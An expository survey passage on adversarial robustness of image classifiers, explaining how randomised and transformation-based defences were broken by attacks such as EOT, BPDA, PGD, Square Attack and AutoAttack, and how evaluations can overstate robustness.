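Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, placed two random steps in front of an ImageNet classifier. The first resizes a 299 by 299 image to a random size between 299 and 330 pixels a side. The second pads the result with zeros to 331 by 331, placing the image at a random position. The two steps allow 12,528 patterns, and the classifier uses a new one each time.

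Kurakin and colleagues had found that iterative adversarial examples rarely fool a second network. Xie and colleagues took this to mean that such attacks fit one exact network too closely. Randomly shifting or resizing the image should then spoil them, because an attacker cannot prepare for a change they can't predict. Single-step attacks transfer better between networks, so for those Xie and colleagues relied on the ensemble adversarial training of Tramèr and colleagues.

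They tested three attackers on images that every undefended network had classified correctly. The table shows the accuracy of Inception v3 with the random steps in place.

| Attack | Unaware of the random steps | Aimed at one fixed pattern | Aimed at 21 fixed patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 10/255 | 52.4% | 51.8% | 32.8% |
| DeepFool | 98.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 96.9% | 97.4% | 62.9% |

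DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack iteratively search for a very small l_2 change that fools the network. The resulting images tend to lie just across the decision boundary, and almost any disturbance can push them back, so high accuracy against these attacks is weak evidence that a defence works. Even so, the defence's accuracy against Carlini–Wagner was 34 points lower when the attack targeted 21 patterns than when it targeted none. Xie and colleagues did not try attacking all the patterns, which they called "computationally impossible".

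One of their experiments suggests that randomness contributed little to the defence. They enlarged each image from 330 to 331 pixels a side, without any random choices. Accuracy against the Carlini–Wagner attack was still 97.8%, because the attack had targeted the network without this resizing.

The organisers' report, *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), confirms that the random steps, combined with an ensemble-trained network, came second of 107 entries in the final of the 2017 competition. The combination scored 0.924, compared with 0.773 for the ensemble-trained network alone, but the attackers could not see the defences.

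### Stochastic activation pruning

Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, put the randomness inside the network. An activation is the output of a single unit. For a layer with activations h_1, h_2, … the method does the following:

1. Turn the sizes of the activations into probabilities, p_j = |h_j| / (|h_1| + |h_2| + …).
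2. Draw r times from the layer's units with these probabilities, putting each unit back after it is drawn.
3. Set to zero every activation that never came up.
4. Divide each of the others by 1 − (1 − p_j)^r, its chance of coming up at least once.

The division keeps each activation the same on average. When r equals the number of units in a large layer, an activation of average size survives about 63% of the time and is then multiplied by about 1.6. Large activations nearly always survive, so the method works on a trained network without retraining.

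Dhillon and colleagues used game theory to argue for pruning activations at random, treating the defender and the attacker as players in a zero-sum game. In a game of this kind, such as rock-paper-scissors, an opponent who knows your fixed choice will beat it, so the best strategy is to choose at random. The theory implies that some random mixture of networks does at least as well as any fixed network, but it gives no reason to think that the mixture produced by pruning activations does. They also tried adding noise to the weights or the activations and pruning weights at random, and found no real benefit. They left open the question of why pruning activations should be different.

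On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 4 levels, an iterative attack cut the ordinary network's accuracy to 31.0%. The pruned network kept 76.7% when the attack averaged the gradient over ten random prunings at each step. Its accuracy fell to 50.8% when Dhillon and colleagues computed the attack on the unpruned network and transferred it to the pruned one. The attack therefore worked better when it ignored the defence than when it took it into account, a pattern that Tramèr and colleagues had traced to gradient masking. Dhillon and colleagues attributed the result to the computation and noise involved in attacking a random network, and still treated the 76.7% as evidence for the defence.

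### Rebuilding the image

Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, tried five transformations to remove the attacker's change from an image before classification. The three simple ones were averaging over random crops, reducing the colour depth to 3 bits, and JPEG compression. The other two rebuilt the image.

Total variance minimisation keeps a random half of the pixel values and finds the smoothest image that roughly matches them. It does this by minimising the mismatch on those pixels plus a multiple of the total variation, which is the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels. Small, isolated changes add a lot to the total variation, so the method tends to remove them. Image quilting replaces each 5 by 5 patch with a similar one from a database of a million patches taken from unaltered photographs. It picks at random among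 the ten nearest matches and hides the seams, so the finished image contains none of the pixels the attacker altered.

Guo and colleagues wanted a defence to be non-differentiable, so that the attacker has no gradient to follow back to the input. They also wanted it to be random, because a change that works on the whole distribution of possible rebuilt images is harder to find than one that fools the network on a single rebuilt image.

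They also said a defence should work against an attacker who has information about it, but none of their attackers took the transformation into account. Quilting did best, stopping 80–90% of attacks, when the attacker worked on a different network. Quilting was not random in that experiment, because it always used the single nearest patch. When the attacker had the retrained network but not the transformation, the better defences classified up to half of the attacked images correctly.

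*On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* (Arnab, Miksik and Torr, 2017) tested input transformations on networks that label every pixel of an image. The transformations helped a great deal against attacks that ignored them, but only marginally against attacks that accounted for them.

### Averaging over the draws

Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner ran the missing tests in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. Their attacker knows the weights, the defence method and the distribution of the random numbers, but not the numbers the defence will draw for a given classification.

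An attacker who computes one gradient gets it for a different random draw from the one the defence will use. Suppose that each pixel's gradient, averaged over all draws, is +1 or −1, and that single draws scatter normally around that average with a standard deviation of 5. A single draw then gives the correct sign for only about 58% of the pixels. The other 42% move the wrong way, so the combined push is only 16% of what it would be if every sign were correct. A single FGSM step is therefore weak, even if the network is no more robust than before.

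Expectation over transformation, or EOT, aims at the average instead. Athalye and other colleagues had introduced it in 2017 to make adversarial examples that survive changes of viewpoint. The attacker looks for the change that maximises the expected loss,

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of E_τ [ L(θ, τ(x + δ), y) ],

where τ is the random transformation. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so the attacker can draw k transformations, compute a gradient through each and take the mean. The PGD step becomes

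x^(t+1) = Π( x^t + α · sign( (1/k) Σ_j ∇_x L(θ, τ_j(x^t), y) ) ),

with new draws τ_1, …, τ_k at every step. If the randomness is in the network instead, as with pruning, the attacker runs the network k times.

Averaging k independent draws, each with variance σ², reduces the variance to σ²/k, because the sum of the draws has variance kσ² and dividing the sum by k divides its variance by k². The standard deviation falls to σ/√k. In the example above, averaging 25 draws reduces the standard deviation from 5 to 1 and gives the correct sign 84% of the time. Averaging 100 draws gives the correct sign 98% of the time.

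Because EOT samples from the 12,528 patterns, it does not have to defeat each one separately. Xie and colleagues had tried a similar attack with 21 patterns, but they used the same 21 throughout, and the adversarial examples overfitted to them. Athalye and colleagues drew new patterns at each step and reduced accuracy from 32.8% to 0.0% at ε = 0.031 (about 8/255). They also made the defence assign every image to a class chosen in advance, and counted a success only if the defence gave the wrong answer in all ten of ten trials.

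Athalye and colleagues reduced the accuracy of activation pruning to 9% at ε = 0.015 and 0% at 0.031. Their attack averaged over ten draws per step, no more than Dhillon and colleagues had used, but it took at least a hundred steps. Dhillon's attack had taken one step per level of change, so four steps at a limit of 4. Athalye and colleagues also fixed exploding gradients, which occurred because the rescaling in the last step of pruning divides by a number close to zero when an activation is tiny.

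### Replacing the missing derivative

EOT alone was enough to defeat random cropping, but JPEG compression and quilting have no useful derivative to average. For these, Athalye and colleagues used backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. Let g be the transformation and f the network, so that the defended classifier computes f(g(x)). A good transformation hardly changes the picture, so g(x) ≈ x, and the derivative of g should be close to that of a function that returns its input unchanged. The attacker therefore runs the real transformation forwards and skips it on the way back:

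∇_x f(g(x)) ≈ ∇_z f(z), evaluated at z = g(x).

Each attack step is slightly wrong, so the attack needs more steps. More generally, the attacker can replace g in the backward pass with any smooth function that resembles it, but the forward pass must still use g itself. When Athalye and colleagues replaced g in both passes, the attack became much weaker or failed completely, presumably because it was then optimising against a different classifier.

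They used EOT and BPDA together against total variance minimisation and quilting. Guo and colleagues' strongest defence had kept over 60% accuracy, but the combined attack reduced this to 0% at the smallest change Guo and colleagues had considered. *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018) reports that the same two techniques defeated three randomised defences, including the cropping one.

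### Nine defences from one conference

Athalye and colleagues examined nine ICLR 2018 papers that reported robustness to white-box attack without a formal proof. Seven relied on what they called obfuscated gradients, meaning gradient masking that results from the design of the defence. They distinguished three types. A *shattered* gradient is missing or wrong, usually because some step is not differentiable. A *stochastic* gradient depends on random draws. A *vanishing or exploding* gradient comes from a very long computation, such as running a generative model many times to clean the image. The table shows the accuracy left after their attacks, with l_2 limits given as root-mean-square changes per pixel.

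| Defence | Type of obfuscation | Dataset | Limit | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | shattered | CIFAR-10 | l_inf, 0.031 | 0% |
| Input transformations | shattered and stochastic | ImageNet | l_2, 0.005 | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality (a detector) | shattered | CIFAR-10 | l_inf, 0.031 | 5% |
| Activation pruning | stochastic | CIFAR-10 | l_inf, 0.031 | 0% |
| Resizing and padding | stochastic | ImageNet | l_inf, 0.031 | 0% |
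| PixelDefend (image cleaning) | vanishing or exploding | CIFAR-10 | l_inf, 0.031 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN (image cleaning) | vanishing or exploding | MNIST | l_2, 0.005 | 55% |
| PGD adversarial training | none | CIFAR-10 | l_inf, 0.031 | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | none | CIFAR-10 | l_inf, 0.015 | 15% |

Athalye and colleagues counted six of the seven defences as completely broken, including the two that kept 5% and 9% accuracy, and Defense-GAN as partially broken. Including the detector is a little harsh, because its designers had not proposed it as a defence.

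Both of the defences with usable gradients were forms of adversarial training. PGD training kept 47% accuracy under attack, close to Mądry and colleagues' own figure, and Athalye and colleagues could not refute any of the original claims. Cascade training uses adversarial examples from an earlier model together with single-step ones that take little compute to generate. Its robustness was not overstated, but it was much weaker than PGD training, which keeps over 70% accuracy at the same perturbation limit of 0.015.

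Obfuscation can also damage adversarial training, as happened with thermometer encoding. This method turns each colour value into a row of ones and zeros, so 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its designers trained the network on attacks made for this encoding and reported 80% accuracy. BPDA reduced that to 30%, well below the accuracy of PGD training without the encoding. The encoding had weakened the attack used in training, so the network had learned to resist a weak attack.

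### Warning signs

The paper lists five results that should make an evaluator suspect the attack:

- A single-step attack does better than an iterative one.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box one.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some images.
- Random search finds adversarial examples in the norm ball where the gradient attack finds none.
- A larger ε does not raise the attack's success rate.

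If the attack works properly, an iterative attacker should do at least as well as a single-step one, because it can always take a single step. A white-box attacker should do at least as well as a black-box one, because it can ignore the extra information. An attacker with no limit on the perturbation should always succeed, because it can replace the photograph with one of something else.

Several of the broken defences had shown these signs in the papers that introduced them. Activation pruning did worse against the transferred attack than against the direct one. Thermometer encoding did too, with 67% accuracy against a transferred attack and a reported 80% against a direct one. FGSM beat both iterative attacks against resizing and padding, but the iterative attacks used a different norm, so the results are not directly comparable. Athalye and colleagues did not present the list as complete,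 and a defence may mask its gradients without showing any of the signs.

They also rejected the argument that a defence is more robust if attacking it takes more computing time. If an attack takes ten seconds on one defence and one second on another, but succeeds equally often, the two are equally robust. Xie and colleagues had dismissed the stronger attack because of its computing time, and Dhillon and colleagues had attributed their odd result to the amount of computation iterative attacks need.

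### Many transformations at once

One possible reply was that these defences had not been random enough. *Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense* (Raff, Sylvester and colleagues, 2019) combined many weak transformations into one defence, BaRT. It selects several transformations at random from a large pool, gives each one random settings and applies them in random order. The pool includes JPEG compression, added noise, swirls, colour and contrast changes, and cropping. Most are easy to defeat alone, but Raff and colleagues hoped that no single change to the image could work against so many combinations.

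Raff and colleagues took the criticism of 2018 seriously and tested BaRT against PGD with both EOT and BPDA. They reported up to 24 times the accuracy of earlier work on ImageNet. According to NVIDIA, the best accuracy under attack was 57.1%, counting an answer as correct if the true class was among the network's top five guesses. With ten transformations, no targeted attack succeeded.

The BaRT paper also measured how closely successive PGD steps agreed in direction. The average absolute cosine similarity was 0.283 with no transformations and 0.016 with ten, which the paper took as evidence that no effective change existed for the attack to find. However, a gradient estimate that was too noisy would give the same result. Two random directions in 150,528 dimensions would average only about 0.002, so some signal probably remained for a better attack to use.

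Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, found one such attack. They rebuilt BaRT because its code and weights were not public. They tested it on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, at ε = 16/255. The original BaRT evaluation trained a small neural network to imitate each transformation and used that network's gradient in the backward pass. The table compares this method with treating every transformation as if it did nothing and with using the exact gradient wherever one exists.

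| Transformations in the pool | No attack | Imitation networks | Treated as doing nothing | Exact where possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 26 | 88.1% | 52.3% | 36.5% | 25.2% |
| The 21 differentiable ones | 87.4% | 65.3% | 41.3% | 26.1% |

The imitation networks were worse than no imitation. In each of them, an output pixel could depend only on input pixels fewer than 11 places away, but cropping an image 224 pixels wide moves its contents much further. They had also been trained on untransformed images, whereas in an attack most of them received images that other transformations had already altered. One poor imitation could spoil the gradient for the whole sequence of transformations. Most of the transformations in the pool were differentiable, so the attacker had never needed to approximate those.

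Sitawarin and colleagues then built a pool of 33 differentiable transformations and used an automated search to find the most robust settings. They also designed a stronger attack, with a different loss and an optimiser better suited to noisy gradients. On Imagenette, the tuned defence kept 85.5% accuracy against AutoAttack (a widely used set of four standard attacks) combined with EOT, 70.8% against ordinary EOT, and 6.3% against the new attack. On CIFAR-10, the new attack made less difference, lowering accuracy from 33.8% to 29.9%.

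EOT gives the attacker the right objective, but gradients estimated from a limited number of draws may still be too noisy for a basic optimiser. An evaluator can then overrate a defence by more than sixty points. Noisy gradients also hamper adversarial training, which needs a strong attack at every update. Sitawarin and colleagues found that adversarial training did little for their defence on Imagenette. It helped more on CIFAR-10, but the defence still performed worse than adversarially trained networks without randomness.

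### Plain PGD is often enough

*On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (Gao, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) tested whether the 2018 attacks had needed EOT by rerunning them with one random draw per step, usually with smaller steps. The original attack on resizing and padding had used 1,000 steps with 30 draws each, or 30,000 gradient computations. Plain PGD succeeded on every image with 200. Against activation pruning, 500 computations worked as well as 5,000. Against Guo and colleagues' transformations, 1,000 steps with one draw each succeeded on 99.0% of images.

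This is because PGD averages over the random draws when it takes many small steps. Over 200 steps with one draw each, the pixel whose gradient has the correct sign only 58% of the time moves about 32 step lengths further in the right direction than in the wrong one. The random part of its movement is typically only about 14 step lengths. The errors that mislead a one-step attack therefore largely cancel over a long run.

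Most of the early randomised defences were weak enough that Mądry and colleagues' existing attack could break them with more steps. This corrects the usual account, in which randomness defeats standard attacks until someone adds EOT. EOT helps when there is much more randomness. With heavy Gaussian noise on the input (a standard deviation of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1), Gao and colleagues reached a targeted success rate of 40.3% using 100 steps with ten draws each, compared with 34.8% using 1,000 steps with one draw each.

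### Tolerating the randomness removes the protection

That much randomness also lowers accuracy on clean images, so defenders retrain the network on randomly transformed images. This makes the network more *invariant*, meaning that its answer depends less on which transformation is drawn. Gao and colleagues argue that this undoes the defence, because if the label never depends on the draw, the defended classifier gives the same answers as the original network and the attacker can ignore the randomness.

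They prove this for a simple problem. The input is a single number x, drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1 centred on the class label, which is equally likely to be −1 or +1. The best classifier predicts the sign of x. The defence adds a random number with mean 1 and standard deviation σ to x. Retraining moves the decision boundary to allow for the shift in the mean, and a majority vote over many draws removes the effect of the noise. The table shows the results of their formulas for σ = 1 and an attacker who can move x by 0.5.

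| Classifier | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack | Correct answers that survive the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |
| Random number added | 71.1% | 60.9% | 85.7% |
| The same, boundary moved | 76.0% | 63.8% | 83.9% |
| The same, with a majority vote | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |

Gao and colleagues measure robustness by the last column, the share of correct answers that survive the attack. On this measure the defence appears to help until retraining and voting remove the gain. In the middle column, the randomised classifier gets fewer answers right under attack than the undefended one at every stage before the vote. A larger share of its correct answers survives only because its own noise has already turned many others into errors. Gao and colleagues similarly say that the apparent robustness of these defences comes from the errors they introduce.

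The proof covers one artificial problem, but experiments on Imagenette support its conclusion. Gao and colleagues tested a network with up to six BaRT transformations, before and after retraining. Retraining brought clean accuracy back above 90% but raised the attack's success rate to nearly 100%. It also weakened the defence that used Gaussian noise, though that defence did not fail completely. Their argument does not affect the separate use of such noise in proofs of robustness.

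*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) converted several randomised defences into deterministic versions and found no loss of robustness, which suggests that randomness was not the source of their protection. Randomness can also help an attacker who can try repeatedly. If a defence misclassifies an image on 5% of its random draws, an attacker who submits that image 50 times has a 92% chance of at least one success.

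Gao and colleagues accept that randomness hinders an attacker who knows little about the transformations and can make only a few queries, because it adds noise to the little information the attacker has. But this attacker may still be able to work out the transformations from the model's outputs and then average over them on a local copy of the model, unless the defender keeps changing them.

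## Attacks without gradients and attacks fitted to the defence (2018 to 2020)

Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attacker who relies on gradients can do much better than PGD, but the conjecture does not cover other attackers. A gradient describes the loss only in a tiny region around one point. If the loss surface is flat, jagged or broken into steps, an attacker may learn more by comparing outputs at points further apart. Several attacks built on this idea appeared from 2017 onwards, and researchers could use them to check robustness figures obtained with PGD.

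### Estimating the slope from outputs

SPSA, the attack that Uesato and colleagues used, compares the losses at x + cv and x − cv, where v is a random pattern of +1s and −1s and c is small. The difference, divided by 2c, is roughly g_1 v_1 + … + g_n v_n, where g is the gradient. Multiplying it by v_i gives

g_i + (the sum of g_j v_j v_i over all other values j),

because v_i times itself is 1. The terms in the sum have random signs, so they average out over many patterns and leave g_i.

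If all 3,072 entries of the gradient have the same size, the unwanted terms from one pattern have a standard deviation 55 times as large as g_i. Reducing that to the size of g_i takes about 3,000 patterns, or 6,000 queries, for a single step. An attacker can make progress with rougher estimates because errors partly cancel over many steps, but the method still takes far more computation than calculating the gradient directly.

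SPSA worked well on defences without useful gradients. Uesato and colleagues used it to reduce accuracy from 15% to 0% for JPEG compression on ImageNet at ε = 2/255, and from 75% to 10% for the image-cleaning defence PixelDefend on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. They also tried it on a CIFAR-10 network trained with PGD, in case training had subtly masked the gradients. The network's accuracy was 51% under SPSA and 47% under the gradient attack, and only 0.2% of images withstood the gradient attack but not SPSA. Uesato and colleagues called this result "far from conclusive", since an attack may fail only because its search is weak.

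### Walking along the decision boundary

An attacker who sees only the final label has no loss to compare. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, got round this by starting from an image that the model already gets wrong. Their Boundary Attack works as follows:

1. Start from random noise that the model misclassifies or, for a targeted attack, from any image that the model puts in the target class.
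2. Make a small random change that keeps the image at the same distance from the original.
3. If the model still gives a wrong label, move the image slightly towards the original.
4. Keep the new image if the label is still wrong, and otherwise return to the previous one.
5. Repeat until even tiny moves towards the original fail.

Near an almost flat boundary, about half of the sideways moves in step 2 should stay on the wrong side. If far fewer do, the attacker shortens the moves.

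On an undefended CIFAR-10 network, the label-only attack's median squared change per pixel value was 5.6 × 10⁻⁶, compared with 5.8 × 10⁻⁶ for DeepFool and 7.5 × 10⁻⁶ for the Carlini–Wagner attack, both of which use gradients. On MNIST, Carlini–Wagner found smaller changes than the label-only attack. Hiding everything except the label therefore slows an attack but does not make adversarial examples much harder to find.

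### Random squares

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) uses random search instead of estimating the gradient, and assumes the attacker can see the score of every class. The l_inf version begins by adding vertical stripes one pixel wide, with each colour channel of each stripe shifted by +ε or −ε at random. The attacker then repeatedly picks a square at a random position and sets each colour channel in it to +ε or −ε relative to the original image. The attacker keeps the change only if it reduces the correct class's lead over the highest-scoring other class.

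The squares shrink on a fixed schedule, much as the step size does in other optimisation methods. With the settings that later became standard, they go from 29 pixels a side to 4 on a CIFAR-10 image. Andriushchenko and colleagues chose squares because the filters in an image network respond to patches of neighbouring pixels. They kept every value at the edge of its range because successful l_inf attacks usually end up there. On ImageNet the attack needed a third to a half of the queries of the best earlier method.

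### AutoAttack

Many evaluations went wrong without any unusual loss surface, because PGD itself had poor settings. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, blamed the fixed step size and the usual training loss, cross-entropy. Their AutoAttack combines four attacks with no settings to tune, and an image counts as robust only if all four fail:

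- **APGD-CE** is PGD with an automatic step size and the cross-entropy loss.
- **APGD-DLR** uses a different loss and aims at each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes in turn.
- **FAB** uses gradients to look for the smallest change that carries the image into one of those nine classes.
- **Square Attack** runs for 5,000 queries.

APGD starts with steps of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole norm ball. In a run of 100 steps, it checks its progress after steps 22 and 41, and more often after that. If fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step size and goes back to the best point so far. The search therefore covers the ball broadly at first, then concentrates on the most promising region.

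The problem with cross-entropy lies in its gradient,

−(1 − p_y) ∇z_y + (the sum of p_i ∇z_i over the wrong classes i),

where z stands for the class scores and p for the probabilities computed from them. When the network is almost certain of the correct class y, all these weights are close to zero. This would not matter in exact arithmetic, because PGD uses only the sign. But if the correct class leads by 200, the other classes have probabilities of about 10⁻⁸⁷, which a computer using ordinary 32-bit numbers rounds to zero. The sign of zero is zero, so PGD stops moving. A defender can cause this by accident, since multiplying every score by a large constant changes no labels.

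Croce and Hein's replacement, the difference of logits ratio, is

−(z_y − the highest wrong score) / (the highest score − the third-highest score).

With scores of 10, 7 and 4, and the first class correct, the DLR loss is −0.5. Multiplying all three scores by 1,000 leaves the loss unchanged. One CIFAR-10 model with 81.30% clean accuracy had 79.67% accuracy under APGD-CE, which uses cross-entropy loss, but only 41.16% under APGD-DLR.

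Across 43 models, average accuracy under the best version of ordinary PGD was 54.84% with cross-entropy and 50.47% with the new loss. Automatic step sizes lowered these figures to 54.00% and 48.53%, so on average the loss mattered more than the step size. Croce and Hein then ran the full AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models. For all but one, it gave a lower accuracy than originally reported, by more than ten points for 13 models and more than thirty for eight.

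### A network that held and one that did not

The table shows how each attack performed against two CIFAR-10 defences with a perturbation limit of about 8/255. The first is the public network of Mądry and colleagues. The second, k-winners-take-all, replaces each ReLU layer with one that keeps its k largest outputs and sets the rest to zero.

| Attack | PGD training | k-winners-take-all |
|---|---|---|
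| None | 87.14% | 79.28% |
| APGD-CE | 44.75% | 39.99% |
| APGD-DLR | 44.28% | 32.34% |
| FAB | 44.75% | 79.28% |
| Square Attack | 53.10% | 20.44% |
| All four | 44.04% | 18.50% |
| Best known attack | 44.04% | 7.40% |

Croce and Hein list an earlier reported accuracy of 47.04% for the PGD-trained network, which AutoAttack lowered by three points. Nearly all of that drop came from better gradient attacks. Square Attack alone left accuracy almost nine points higher than APGD-DLR did, and combining all four attacks lowered it by only a quarter of a point more than APGD-DLR alone, so the attack that doesn't use gradients added almost nothing. The conjecture about first-order attacks has held up well for this network.

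Against k-winners-take-all, Square Attack was by far the strongest of the four attacks, while FAB found no adversarial examples. The designers had deliberately made the activation discontinuous to disrupt gradients, and had reported accuracy of about 50%. A tiny change to the image can alter which outputs are among the k largest, which makes the loss jump. The gradient is correct between jumps but gives no information about the loss beyond them. According to the RobustBench leaderboard, the final drop in accuracy, from 18.50% to 7.40%, took 30 restarts of Square Attack and one of APGD-CE.

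The leaderboard's entry rules are meant to keep out defences of this type. Croce and colleagues exclude randomised classifiers, models whose gradients are zero over most of the input space, and models that run an optimisation loop while classifying. They accept that this may bias the ranking, and say they will lift the restrictions once reliable standard tests exist for such models.

The rules don't catch every case, so the leaderboard flags AutoAttack results that may be unreliable and also lists the best known attack. One entry, which adds a component based on differential equations to an existing robust network, kept 71.28% accuracy under AutoAttack. Adversarial examples transferred from the original network reduced this to 64.20%, below the original network's 66.56%, so the added component had made the network less robust.

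### Thirteen defences, thirteen attacks

AutoAttack applies the same procedure to every model, whereas an adaptive attacker studies the finished defence and designs an attack for it. By 2020 nearly all new defence papers included some attack of this adaptive kind. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined whether these tests were good enough. They chose thirteen defences from leading conferences to cover a range of ideas, and got past them all. The image results below mostly use a perturbation bound of about 8/255, and are for CIFAR-10 unless the table gives another dataset.

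| Defence | Idea | Result of the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all | keep only each layer's largest outputs | accuracy 50.0% → 0.16% with adversarial training |
| The Odds Are Odd | detect class scores that shift unusually under noise | detection rate 71.4% → 0% |
| Generative classifier | score each class with a model of how images arise | every attack succeeded |
| Sparse Fourier transform | compress the image to remove changes to a few pixels | median of 14.8 changed pixels on MNIST, about 15 without the defence |
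| Max-Mahalanobis loss | draw each class towards a fixed centre | accuracy below 0.5% |
| Error-correcting codes | combine many yes-or-no classifiers | accuracy 57% → below 5% |
| Ensemble diversity | train several networks to differ | accuracy 48.4% → 0% at ε = 0.01 |
| EMPIR | vote among networks of different numerical precision | accuracy 1.5% |
| Temporal dependency | compare a speech transcript with that of part of the recording | no attack detected, with changes 12% larger than without the defence |
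| Mixup inference | blend the input with other images | accuracy about 57% → 43.9%, against 42.5% without the defence |
| ME-Net | drop random pixels and rebuild the image | accuracy 50% → 32% with adversarial training |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | train one robust detector for each class | accuracy 30% → 11% in one version, 55% → 37% in another |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength | detect inputs by their response to noise and to further attack | accuracy 0%, no attack detected |

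Most of the successful attacks still used gradient descent, with a better loss or more careful settings. The ensemble-diversity defence had been tested against PGD with only ten steps. Tripling the step size cut its accuracy from 48% to 26%, and using 250 steps cut it to 10%. Running the attack three times per image cut it to 7%. An attack that starts from a misclassified image and uses gradients to follow the decision boundary cut it to zero.

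In other cases the original attack had optimised the wrong objective. Asymmetrical adversarial training has one detector per class, and an attacker needs to fool only the detector for the class the model chooses. The original test maximised the highest score among the detectors for all wrong classes, but that score might not belong to the chosen class. Tramèr and colleagues targeted one wrong class at a time and raised the score of that class's detector. They had expected this defence to hold because its designers "seemed to have done everything right".

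The designers of the error-correcting defence reported nearly 40% accuracy at an l_inf limit of 0.5. This was a clear warning sign, because an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey at that limit. An unstable sequence of logarithms and exponentials in the code caused the result. Tramèr and colleagues removed the sequence and repeated the attack from several starting points.

Only a few cases required more than ordinary gradients. To attack k-winners-take-all, Tramèr and colleagues estimated the average slope around the image at every step from 20,000 randomly shifted copies, which smooths over the jumps. Their result of 0.16% is for a different network from the one on the leaderboard. As with thermometer encoding, though, the combination did worse than PGD training alone.

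Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, since a defender can always design a useless defence that happens to stop a given attack. AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's ensemble, had been only partly successful on two of the four defences that both groups tested, and it does not apply directly to detectors. But hand-made attacks aren't always stronger. On ME-Net with adversarial training, AutoAttack with gradients averaged over random draws left 26.3% accuracy, compared with the 32% in the table, though the two groups may have tested different copies of the network.

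### Comparing PGD with the true worst case

Even when several attacks agree, there may be adversarial examples that all of them miss. The exact search of Tjeng and colleagues can rule these out, at least for small networks. Their results on the four MNIST networks described earlier can be used to calculate how many of the vulnerable images PGD found. An image is vulnerable here if the network classifies it correctly but an adversarial example exists within the limit.

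| ε | Vulnerable images | Found by PGD | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.49% of the test set | 2.22% | 89% |
| 0.2 | 6.45% | 5.31% | 82% |
| 0.3 | 14.39% | 11.30% | 79% |
| 0.4 | 22.85% | 13.09% | 57% |

PGD's estimate of robust accuracy is close to the true value at small limits largely because few images are vulnerable. PGD still misses one in nine of the vulnerable images at ε = 0.1 and more than two in five at ε = 0.4. Each network was trained for its own limit, so differences between the networks, as well as the larger limit, may explain why PGD misses a larger share at 0.4.

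Part of the gap on MNIST comes from relying on gradients. Square Attack, which uses random search instead, beat both versions of APGD on most of the MNIST models that Croce and Hein tested at ε = 0.3. Mądry and colleagues' network kept 90.57% accuracy under each APGD attack and 88.56% under Square Attack. On another model the difference was more than five points. The most robust model has a proven robust accuracy of at least 93.32%. The better APGD attack left it with 94.88% and Square Attack with 93.97%, so Square Attack closed more than half of the distance between the APGD result and the proven bound.

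On CIFAR-10, the best check of this type uses a five-layer network from the RobustBench leaderboard that was trained to make proofs easy. Its proven robust accuracy is 32.24% and its accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%, so AutoAttack missed existing adversarial examples for at most 0.4% of the test images. This is strong evidence for AutoAttack on this network, but the network's clean accuracy is only 44.73%. No comparable proof exists for the large networks with much higher accuracy, where the evidence for PGD is that different attacks give similar results.

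### Noise against query attacks

Brendel and colleagues remarked that a defender can easily disrupt attacks that estimate gradients from scores, by adding randomness such as dropout, which switches off random units. Each query then returns the loss plus noise. Suppose a change to the image lowers the loss by 0.01, and the noise in each query has a standard deviation of 0.1. An attacker who compares one query before the change with one after it has only a 53% chance of correctly judging that the loss fell. Averaging 20 queries on each side raises this to 62%, and averaging 400 raises it to 92%.

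Averaging can therefore undo the effect of the noise, but the number of queries needed grows with the square of the noise level. It also rises as the search nears a solution, because the remaining improvements get smaller. Noise causes a further problem for Square Attack, which compares each new loss with the best so far, because that best value may be due to chance.

Croce and Hein tested a randomised ensemble of networks with 82.39% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. Square Attack, averaging 20 queries for each decision, left accuracy at 78.61% after 1,000 rounds. APGD-CE, averaging 20 gradients per step, reduced it to 48.81%, and the combined attacks reduced it to 45.56%. The gap between Square Attack and APGD-CE was thirty points, compared with about eight on the PGD-trained network without randomness. Some of the difference is due to the shorter search, since Square Attack normally runs for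 5,000 rounds, but averaging 20 queries was clearly far from enough to offset the randomness.

Brendel and colleagues had hoped that attacks using only labels would work better against randomised defences, but according to Tramèr and colleagues, these attacks also do poorly. Such attacks end very close to the decision boundary, where a slightly different random draw can restore the correct label. Croce and Hein left FAB out of their tests of randomised models for the same reason.

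So noise hinders an attacker who can only send queries, which can help a defender who limits the number of queries. But resisting such an attacker does not show that a model is robust. ME-Net's designers had reported success against both SPSA and the Boundary Attack, but Tramèr and colleagues averaged 40 gradients at each step and lowered the accuracy of the version without adversarial training from 35% to 15%.

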